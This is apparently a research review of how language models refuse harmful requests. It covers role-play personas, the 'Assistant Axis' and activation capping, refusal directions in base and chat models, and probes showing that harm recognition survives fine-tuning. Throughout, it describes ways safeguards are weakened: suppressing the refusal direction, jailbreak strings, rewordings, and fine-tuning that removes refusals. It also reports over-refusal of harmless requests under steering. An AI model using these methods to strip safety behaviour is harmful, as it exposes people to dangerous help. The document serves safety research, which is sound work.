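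A request sincerely meant as a joke can still produce harmful advice. A method of hiding income works even if the person who asked for it was joking, and anyone else who reads the answer can use it. The details a user asks for are often more informative than whether the request is called a joke or a story, because a comic accountant's scheme or a fictional poisoner's recipe doesn't have to work in real life.

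In other requests, the joke itself may be harmful. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) tests requests for jokes about social groups. Some ask openly for mockery, while others use words such as "lighthearted" or "harmless". The paper warns that people could also use the milder requests maliciously. *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization* (2026) scores humour, toxicity and stereotyping in original stand-up jokes, versions with the humour removed, and versions that a model had made funny again. It finds that models can learn and reproduce harmful patterns when they generate humour.

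Safety-trained models don't handle stated intentions consistently either. *SciIntBench* (2026) measures how models respond to requests that violate research integrity, such as fabricating data. When the requests were most open, models refused 90.5% of those from users who seemed naive or misguided, but only 76.2% from users who were explicit about misconduct and 71.6% from users who wanted to take shortcuts, the lowest rate. If the models were judging intent as a person might, they would presumably have refused the users who were explicit about misconduct most often.

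### Holding a model near its default character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and tricksters, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per character. They used a judge model to discard answers that were out of character. They then averaged each tested model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes as it writes, across the remaining answers.

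The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the Assistant. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were towards the Assistant's end of the scale, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were towards the other. The default Assistant was close to the extreme at its end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average of the role-played characters to the default Assistant.

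They also tested this direction in two base models. Pushing the models towards the Assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as people in helpful jobs, such as therapists and consultants. So later training seems to build the Assistant partly from kinds of people the base model has already learned to imitate, as Marks and colleagues propose.

Next, they tested whether moving away from the Assistant made harmful answers more likely. Each model answered a harmless question in character, then received a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful help in the second, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. This fits the formula, in which the compliance rate depends on both how the new character behaves and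 how much weight the Assistant has lost.

To hold a model near its default character, Lu and colleagues limited how far its internal states could move along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $h$ is an internal state, $v$ is the direction of the Assistant Axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far $h$ lies along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. The program changes the state only when this measure falls below $\tau$, and then raises it to $\tau$. For example, if $\tau$ is 5 and the state is at 3, the program adds two units in the Assistant direction and leaves the rest of the state alone. The researchers set the actual $\tau$ at about the Assistant's typical value.

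They applied the limit to Qwen and Llama and tested it on 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a character likely to comply. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, Qwen still played a dishonest broker but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. A model can therefore stay in a role without giving all the help the role implies.

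This is stronger evidence for the character account than compliance rates alone, because the researchers changed the internal state and the behaviour changed with it. But more than 40% of the harmful answers remained. The axis may miss parts of the Assistant's character that don't lie along a single direction, and some harmful answers may have causes unrelated to character. Lu and colleagues also didn't test any reasoning models or any of the most capable models of the time.

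They also didn't test uncensored models. The formula suggests that the limit would do much less on these models, because their default character is willing to comply. Holding such a model near its Assistant character might make the crooked accountant sound more like a consultant without making the advice any safer.

### What the character account may leave out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains. At one extreme, the model might only simulate characters and have no goals of its own. At the other, it might have its own goals and use the Assistant as a mask. Between these, training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. Training might also add something like a filter on whatever any character says, which is especially relevant to refusal because a change of character would not by itself switch the filter off.

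Some safety behaviour appears even when the Assistant is not speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a set of instructions for making a biological weapon, without the usual chat formatting. The model changed the subject every time. The Assistant's caution may have spread to the model's other characters, or the model may have separately learned to avoid such text. In either case, training did more than select a cautious character for the base model to play.

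In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide its next task. One result led to a task it preferred and the other to a harmful one. It gave the first result a probability of 88% and the second 1%. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave each result about 50%. Again, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

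Models can also stop playing a character. When a user's message looked like a placeholder in a computer program, Claude Opus 4.5 continued the program instead of replying as the Assistant. Certain meaningless strings of text can make models comply with harmful requests, although the strings contain no obvious information about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues think these strings disrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant, much as drink might disrupt an author's portrayal of a character. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to disprove, because the same explanation could be given for almost any odd behaviour.

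The account may explain refusal less completely than most other behaviours. Most of the internal features researchers find in a fine-tuned model already exist in its base model, but a small share are new, under 1% in one 2025 study. Marks and colleagues report that the new features often relate to refusal. Safety training may therefore build part of the refusal mechanism, as well as select a cautious character that the base model could already play.

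## Do models refuse without being trained to?

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests even though they have had no separate safety training. In the tests below, they refuse between about an eighth and just over half of such requests, while chat models usually refuse 90% or more. Safety training therefore accounts for most refusals but not all, and removing its effects may leave the base model's learned tendency to refuse.

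In 2024 many researchers assumed that models refuse only if they are trained to. They expected a base model to respond to a harmful request with an answer, another question or nonsense, but not with a polite refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave researchers a way to look for refusal inside a model. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model read 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and the researchers recorded its internal states at the assistant start, when it had read the whole request but written nothing. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

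$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the internal state on request $x$, and $n$ is the number of requests of each kind. Averaging mostly cancels out the subjects of individual requests and leaves what the harmful ones have in common. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but suppose a state had only two, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

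Refusal depends causally on this direction. The models largely stopped refusing when Arditi and colleagues suppressed it, and refused even to list the benefits of yoga when the researchers strengthened it. The direction is named for this effect, but the researchers accept that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger", which a model could recognise without refusing.

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in the base versions of four of the chat models. They measured how closely the base models' states matched it using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. As in the chat models, the match was close on harmful requests and much weaker on harmless ones. They concluded that safety training uses a representation the base model already has.

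This result shows that base models distinguish the two kinds of request, but according to the same appendix, they do not refuse harmful requests.

### Base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They formatted 100 harmful requests as chats and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing everything.

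Because wording alone can mislead, the researchers also checked some of the replies by reading them. They warn that small changes to a prompt can alter a base model's behaviour considerably, so the exact figure of 48% matters less than the finding that refusals were common. They credit Qi and colleagues with finding such refusals earlier, in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and the first Gemma 7B.

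They also found that strengthening the refusal direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or its chat version. Suppressing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. In these two families, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already producing refusals.

Meta trained LLaMA 1 on web text collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet it too refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Strengthening the base model's own refusal direction often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", a response stating that the model does not understand the request or cannot carry it out. Suppressing the direction did not stop the base model's refusals, although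 the same technique worked on Vicuna.

Chat training may therefore have given LLaMA 1 a largely new way of refusing. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model and sometimes just repeated the request, so the age of its training text is not the only possible explanation.

### Were they really base models?

Several readers of the post objected that newer "base" models were trained on more than ordinary web text. Qwen 2's training text included instruction data and material generated by Qwen 1.5 models, and readers suspected that Qwen 1.5 was trained on similar data. Google filtered Gemma 2's training text to remove unsafe material.

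Either practice could produce refusals. Text written by chatbots contains refusals that a model can learn to copy. Filtering could have a less direct effect. If it removes passages in which someone answers a harmful request, refusals make up a larger share of the remaining responses, so the model becomes more likely to produce one. On this view, the base models had received a kind of safety training, even if it wasn't called that.

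Kissane and colleagues acknowledged that they knew too little about how Qwen and Gemma were made. To address this, they relied mainly on LLaMA 1, whose training text was too old to contain ChatGPT's answers. They also tested Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests, and many of its other replies were nonsense.

One critic suspected that filtering was the main cause but withdrew the suggestion after considering LLaMA 1. The critic still thought that filtering and chatbot text probably explained why newer base models refuse so fluently. This view is reasonable because LLaMA 1 refused about as often as the three models did on average, which suggests that chatbot text affects how a base model refuses more than whether it does. Pythia's low rate fits this explanation less well, and the models are too few and differ too much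 in size, age and training text to settle the question.

### A polite assistant refuses more

More surprisingly, Pythia refused 100% of the harmful requests, up from 13%, when the researchers added the system prompt written for Vicuna. This short prompt introduces a chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, but it doesn't mention harm, rules or refusing.

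The weights were the same in both tests, so the change came entirely from the text. Refusal must depend partly on which character the text describes, as the character account predicts. One reader pointed out that assistants often refuse instructions, especially harmful ones, and another added that a base model would probably expect a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous. Nobody in the discussion tested the henchman claim. If it is right, the same base model, with no safety training, might refuse to explain tax evasion as a polite assistant but explain it as a crooked accountant.

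The description may also have affected the main experiment. Gemma's base model mostly repeated requests or wrote nonsense until the researchers adjusted the chat format, partly by labeling the speaker "assistant" instead of "model". They changed the label to get coherent replies, but it also gave the model a description of the speaker.

The 100% figure needs some caution, because many of Pythia's replies were incompetent refusals and the researchers gave no matching figure for harmless requests. A model that refused every request would also score 100%. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a similar case in Hausa, a West African language. Before any safety tuning, the model refused all 500 harmful prompts, but it seemed safe mainly because it wrote Hausa badly. A judge model rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful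 on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

Pythia, too, probably refused some requests because it couldn't fulfill them. This explanation is less convincing for the three models in the main test, because they refused 48% of harmful requests but only 3% of harmless ones.

### Learning from refusals alone

If base models already connect harmful requests with refusal, a little training should be enough to bring the connection out. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested this with response tuning, a version of instruction tuning that leaves out the requests. The two methods try to minimise slightly different quantities:

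$$L_{\text{instruction}} = -\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i}) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{response}} = -\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_i$ is the next token of the example answer and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. The second formula has no $x$, so the model learns what answers look like without being given the requests.

An and colleagues applied response tuning to four base models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the models could then answer ordinary requests. Human raters found 90% of Gemma 2 9B's answers acceptable, averaged over three training datasets. But models trained on full pairs followed detailed instructions more exactly.

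For the safety test, the researchers added 100, 200 or 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary answers, again without the requests. The tuned models refused far more harmful requests than models that had seen no refusals. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on full pairs, though this took more examples, and they did not refuse harmless requests much more often. Since the training never showed which requests to refuse, the ability to distinguish them must have come largely from the base models.

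The example refusals helped the models by explaining the safety rule behind each refusal. An explanation of why someone shouldn't make a weapon, for example, reveals a lot about the missing request. The experiment therefore shows that a model can match a refusal to the right kind of request, but not that it could have worked out the rules by itself.

An and colleagues also tested two base models without changing their weights. They put a few example answers, including one refusal, in the prompt and left out the requests being answered. The models handled harmful requests about as well as they did when the prompt included those requests. This resembles the Pythia result, except that the prompt showed how the assistant behaves instead of describing it.

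### Later tests of base models

Work since 2024 has confirmed that base models refuse some harmful requests, but it has complicated the claim that chat training only strengthens this existing tendency. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests. A version fine-tuned on example answers refused 99%, and Meta's finished chat model refused 98%.

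They also found that the base model's refusal direction had little in common with the chat model's. Adding the chat model's direction to its internal states made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. The gap was also wide in Gemma 2 9B (75% and 9%) and smaller in Qwen 1.5 0.5B (68% and 27%). The exception was the fine-tuned version of Llama, which refused 85% of harmless requests when given the base model's direction.

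These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones even though the studies share two models, possibly because they used different tests. Arditi and colleagues took directions from chat models and looked for them in base models, and much of the evidence from Kissane and colleagues also came from applying chat-model directions to base models. Du and colleagues mainly took directions from base models and tested them in chat models. A base model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in several ways, only some of which matter much for refusal in the chat model trained from it. If so, chat training would select and strengthen an existing distinction, and might also add new mechanisms.

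The most recent test, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), used the base version of Olmo 3 7B. The prompts added only the plain labels "User" and "Assistant" to each request. The model refused 56.3% of unsafe requests and 5.5% of safe ones that were written to resemble unsafe ones. For example, it refused all eight times when asked how to commit a massacre, but never when asked how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

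| Base model | Source | How refusals were counted | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Kissane and colleagues | Opening phrases | 13% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Du and colleagues | Opening phrases | 21% | 1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | Kissane and colleagues | Opening phrases | 48% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Wang and colleagues | A judge model that read the whole reply | 56% | 5.5% |

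The tests used different requests and scoring methods, so the models can't be ranked from the table. In the last test, Olmo gave harmful content in 27.3% of its replies to unsafe requests. About 16% of its replies to those requests were neither refusals nor harmful.

Olmo's training text is public, so researchers can check more directly where refusals come from. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from it containing paragraphs that begin with typical refusal wording, such as "As an AI". The objection that readers raised about Qwen can therefore be raised about Olmo too, especially because Olmo's developers included instruction data in mid-training.

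Finding refusals in the training text doesn't prove that they caused the model's behaviour. The researchers showed a causal link for mathematical reasoning by replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in Olmo's mid-training text and retraining the model. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well on mathematics problems as "Think step by step". They didn't make a similar edit to the refusals. Some developers now write refusals into base-model training text on purpose, as in *Safety Pretraining* (2025).

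### More than one refusal direction

Later work has also challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for cones, which are groups of directions in which every positive mixture also controls refusal. It found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found may be only one of many that control refusal.

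In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether models decline different kinds of request in the same way. They compared 11 sets of requests, including some that were harmful, were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities, or assumed the model was a person. Each set gave a different direction. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were almost unrelated.

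Strengthening any one of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and it made the model refuse more harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The style of refusal depended on the direction. For example, one direction led to replies that cited a policy, and another to requests for missing information. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus more specialised features that shape each kind.

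Suppressing the direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety. So the single-direction account describes safety refusals fairly well, but refusal in general less well.

### Why uncensored models still refuse

The uncensored models that Sokhansanj tested refused about one request in six, excluding responses that were errors or nonsense. The reasons probably depend on how each model became uncensored.

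An uncensored model that is just a base model can refuse because of what it learned from its training text, and it will refuse more often if the prompt describes a well-behaved assistant. Models tuned on filtered data start from the same kind of base. Filtering the tuning examples doesn't remove the refusals from the base model's training text, so a request unlike any of the examples may still trigger a refusal. The filter may also have missed some refusals. An and colleagues found that 100 refusals among 1,000 other answers had a clear effect, but they didn't test smaller numbers, so it is uncertain whether a few missed refusals would matter.

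An attempt to remove a safety-trained model's refusals may weaken the main mechanism behind them but leave others working, so the model still refuses some requests. Further training can also leave some refusals in place. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning (training that can change every weight) on harmless data.

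Some of the remaining refusals are unrelated to safety. A model playing the crooked accountant might reply that it can't log in to the user's bank account, or that it can't correct a tax return it hasn't seen. Both replies are accurate, and the user would be worse off if the model pretended otherwise.

Suppressing a model's refusals can also leave its description of them unchanged. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals in Llama 3 8B, then asked the model which of five requests it would reject. It picked the same three as the original model, though its reasons made little sense. A model's description of its own refusals is therefore poor evidence of what it will refuse.

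The system prompt also affects whether a model refuses. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 2 models with suppressed refusals complied much less often when given their standard system prompt, which asks for safe and ethical answers. The same prompt had little effect on Qwen models. So a person who starts a chat by describing a responsible assistant may get refusals from one uncensored model and none from another.

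## Does a model that has stopped refusing still recognise harm?

In most tests, a model that has stopped refusing still recognises harm. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, but its internal states still separate those requests from harmless ones about as well as before. The change appears later, in the state the model computes just before the first word of its answer. Fewer tests cover models deliberately trained to comply, but most of them had similar results.

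In this section, a model "recognises" harm if harmful and harmless requests reliably produce internal states that a simple classifier can tell apart. This doesn't mean that the model understands harm as a person does, or that the difference affects its answers.

### Two explanations for a lost refusal

Suppose an accountancy firm fine-tunes a safety-trained model on its letters to clients, none of which involve fraud. The model used to refuse when asked directly how to hide income, but now it answers. It may no longer distinguish this question from one about claiming expenses, or it may distinguish them as well as before but answer both.

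Compliance rates can't show whether a model has stopped recognising harm or still recognises it and complies anyway, because its answers would be the same in both cases. A model that no longer recognises harm needs to relearn what is harmful, while one that still does only needs to start refusing again.

Researchers can look for the distinction with a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each internal state $h$ a score:

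$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers choose the probe's parameters $w$ and $b$ so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. If the scores also separate requests that were not used to fit the probe, the model's internal states must contain information about harmfulness.

### Harm and refusal in different places

What researchers find depends on which token they examine. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares internal states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, just before the model's first word. The model has read the whole request by both points.

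They first located two clusters of states, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. They then compared the model's mistakes with these clusters. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the request, but closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the assistant start. Harmless requests that it refused showed the reverse pattern. So the state at the end of the request seemed to reflect whether the request was harmful, and the state at the end of the assistant start seemed to reflect whether the model would refuse it.

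Zhao and colleagues raise the objection that the model might have misjudged some requests by the start of the assistant's turn, in which case both sets of states would reflect harm. To test this, they calculated a harmfulness direction in the same way as the refusal direction, but from states at the end of the request. In Llama 2, the two directions barely overlap, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

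Strengthening either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show what each direction represents. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Judging a request harmful usually goes with refusing it, but here that judgement called for an agreeable word.

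Asked whether a request about baking a cake was harmful, the model answered "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weaker than it looks, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, and strengthening the refusal direction produced "No" even when the request was about making a bomb. The refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever the question. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made the model more likely to call the cake harmful and less likely to use a refusing word, which is good evidence that the two directions have different functions.

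Zhao and colleagues also found that some rewordings that get past a model's refusals weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal intact. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that links the harm and refusal directions.

### How harmless data can weaken refusal

Refusals can weaken without anyone intending it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used collections of harmless instructions, then tested them with 330 harmful requests. After one pass through one collection, the share of answers that received a judge model's highest harm score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fraud and economic harm, the categories closest to the accountant's advice, were among those where refusals weakened most consistently.

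The researchers suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might work against training it to be harmless, but they did not test either idea.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 initially complied with none of the harmful test requests. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, they complied with 59.6% and 85.7% of them. Two other abilities the models had gained through earlier fine-tuning declined much less, so general forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

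### A fixed probe in 138 models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They took eight chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral, Gemma and OLMo families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets: two of general instructions and one each of programming instructions, mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They repeated each run three times with different random choices.

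These 120 models used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Another 18 came from fully fine-tuning two of the models on the three instruction datasets. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138, which the researchers describe as models whose refusal weakened.

They trained probes on the original models, at the end of the request and at the end of the tokens that open the assistant's turn, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Reusing the same probes tests whether the information is still there in the same form. A newly trained probe would show only that it still exists somewhere in the states.

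Their main measure is separation, written $d'$, which is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. Retention compares this separation before and after fine-tuning:

$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

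For example, if the average scores are 10 points apart and the spread $\sigma$ is 2, then $d'$ is 5. If fine-tuning narrows the gap to 5 points and widens the spread to 2.5, $d'$ falls to 2 and retention is 0.4. Harmful requests might still score higher than nearly all the harmless ones, so a test based only on their ranking would miss most of the change.

The table gives median retention for several kinds of probe.

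| Probe | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal held | Just before answer, refusal weakened | Just before answer, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harm, retrained on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harm, frozen, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of request, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

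Retention at the end of the request ranged from 0.97 to 1.13 on the main set of requests across all 138 models, including a version of Ministral that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Retention had almost no relation to compliance. We would expect it to be lowest in the most compliant models if they had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

Just before the answer, however, the more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation it retained between harmful and harmless requests (rank correlation −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed where they were. In a typical model with weakened refusal, the probe's original threshold missed 39% of harmful requests at this point. At the end of the request, it missed at most 3%.

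The last row of the table is a control, a probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm. This probe also lost separation just before the answer. Some loss is expected there because any fine-tuning on answers changes how a model begins them. But the loss of the harm signal was greater when refusal weakened, and it followed the change in refusal much more closely.

### Following individual requests

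One test request asks for instructions for robbing a bank. Cao and colleagues placed each request on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. Just before the answer, the bank request scored 1.02 in the original Llama 3.1 8B, which refused it. It scored 0.52 in a version fine-tuned on general instructions, which complied, and 1.01 in a version fine-tuned on mathematics problems, which still refused. At the end of the request, the probe still classified it as harmful in both fine-tuned versions.

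A lower score makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The score for a different request fell from 0.97 to 0.30 after the same general fine-tuning, but the model still declined it, giving a specific warning instead of a stock refusal.

Across the models with weakened refusal, harmful requests that got an answer scored 0.95 at the end of the request. Just before the response, their median score was 0.39, compared with 0.62 for requests the models still refused. The original model's scores did little to predict which requests would get an answer, so the answered requests were not simply borderline cases.

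### Why the change comes just before the answer

An earlier finding helps explain why refusal is so easy to disturb at this point. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their base versions at each token of a set of harmful answers:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<k}) \;\big\|\; P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<k})\big)$$

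Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before token $k$, and $D_k$ measures how differently the two models predict the next token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers.

A model trained in this way can look very safe. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose safety training cuts the first probability from 0.8 to 0.01 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.72 to 0.009, but the model is still as likely to finish a harmful answer once it has started one. In the researchers' tests, safety-trained models often continued harmful answers that were already under way.

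The researchers also started the Llama 2 7B base model's answers with an apology and the words "I cannot", which reduced harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned what usually follows such words, so safety training only had to make it likely to start with them.

The usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals don't start by giving harmful help and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so once these all begin with refusals, it does little to correct what the model would write after a different opening.

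Fine-tuning on harmless answers also teaches a model how to begin its answers, so it can easily overwrite what safety training taught. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they strongly limited changes to the first five tokens of the answer, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. Protecting the opening preserved most of the refusals, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

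In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in newer models. They compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and measured how strongly each part of the network favoured words of refusal over words of compliance. Harm was already detectable in the base models, and later training did not consistently make it easier to detect. But in all 18 pairs, it strengthened the push towards refusal on harmful requests, especially in the last quarter of the network.

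They also studied six models that can write out their reasoning before answering. Harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only just before the answer began. Refusal can therefore depend on the opening of the answer even after a long chain of reasoning. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reduces this dependence by making unsafe text less likely well beyond the opening tokens.

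### Why some harmless data do more damage

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven main models with LoRA. Fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusal in 39 of 42 versions, and fine-tuning on programming instructions did so in 15 of 21. Mathematics data weakened refusal in only 3 of 21 versions, all of them versions of OLMo 2 13B, and medical questions did not weaken it in any.

The most likely reason is that many harmful requests take the same form as requests in general instruction data, such as asking the model to explain, list or plan something. The example answers in those data begin to help at once, and that habit carries over to harmful requests. A mathematics problem looks nothing like a request for help with tax evasion, so learning to start a calculation needn't change how the model responds to that request.

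Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation and left the question open. The researchers they cite variously blame harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, unusual examples, and similarity between the new data and the original safety data.

The form of the data cannot fully explain why refusal weakens either. Training on mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 percentage points. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 became less safe after training on summaries and on database queries, both narrow tasks, but hardly changed after training on mathematics. Gemma 1.1 7B hardly changed after any of the three. The original model and chance also affect the result. In four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, refusal weakened in some of the three LoRA runs and held in others.

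### Readable is not the same as used

A probe shows that information is present in a model's states, but the model may not use it when it answers. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. They also leave the most direct test for future work, which is whether the surviving harm signal can restore a fine-tuned model's refusals. Steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues provide causal evidence, but for models that had not lost their refusals.

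Probes can also respond to wording instead of harm. Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which may differ in style. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and models with weakened refusal retained a median of 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request. It is therefore a little too strong to say that fine-tuning leaves recognition untouched, although much more of the separation was lost just before the answer.

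*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about probes. Probes trained on base models kept most of their accuracy on models made from them. But on an unfamiliar set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Such a probe might flag a detective story because it mentions poison.

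### Models deliberately trained to comply

In the main experiment, training on harmless data weakened refusal as a side effect in 84 of the 138 models. Those models may differ from deliberately uncensored ones. But when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the internal harm signal hardly changed.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a closer equivalent of the frozen-probe test. They trained six safety-trained models on harmful examples until the models almost never refused, then applied probes from the original models. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the probes gave the harmful one the higher score 75% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and layer. A classifier that only counted words did so about 84% of the time, and the probes beat it in 67 of 72 measurements. However, the scores had shifted,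 so in most of the measurements the probes' original thresholds sorted no more than 60% of requests correctly.

These results are less clear-cut than those for harmless fine-tuning, but the probes read the states just before the answer, where harmless fine-tuning also does the most damage. Lee and colleagues confirmed that base models separate harmful from harmless requests almost as well as safety-trained models do. A model tuned on data with the refusals filtered out should therefore recognise harm too, even though nobody trained it to refuse.

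Removing refusals without retraining gave a similar result in OLMo 3 7B. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, suppressed the model's refusal direction. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgements changed by only two percentage points and a probe for moral content stayed fully accurate. This is a limited test because the model refused few requests to begin with. Reblitz-Richardson also found that refusal in this model depended on a narrow signal of harm and drew little on the wider moral information the model used to judge right and wrong. Refusal in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to draw on that information more broadly.

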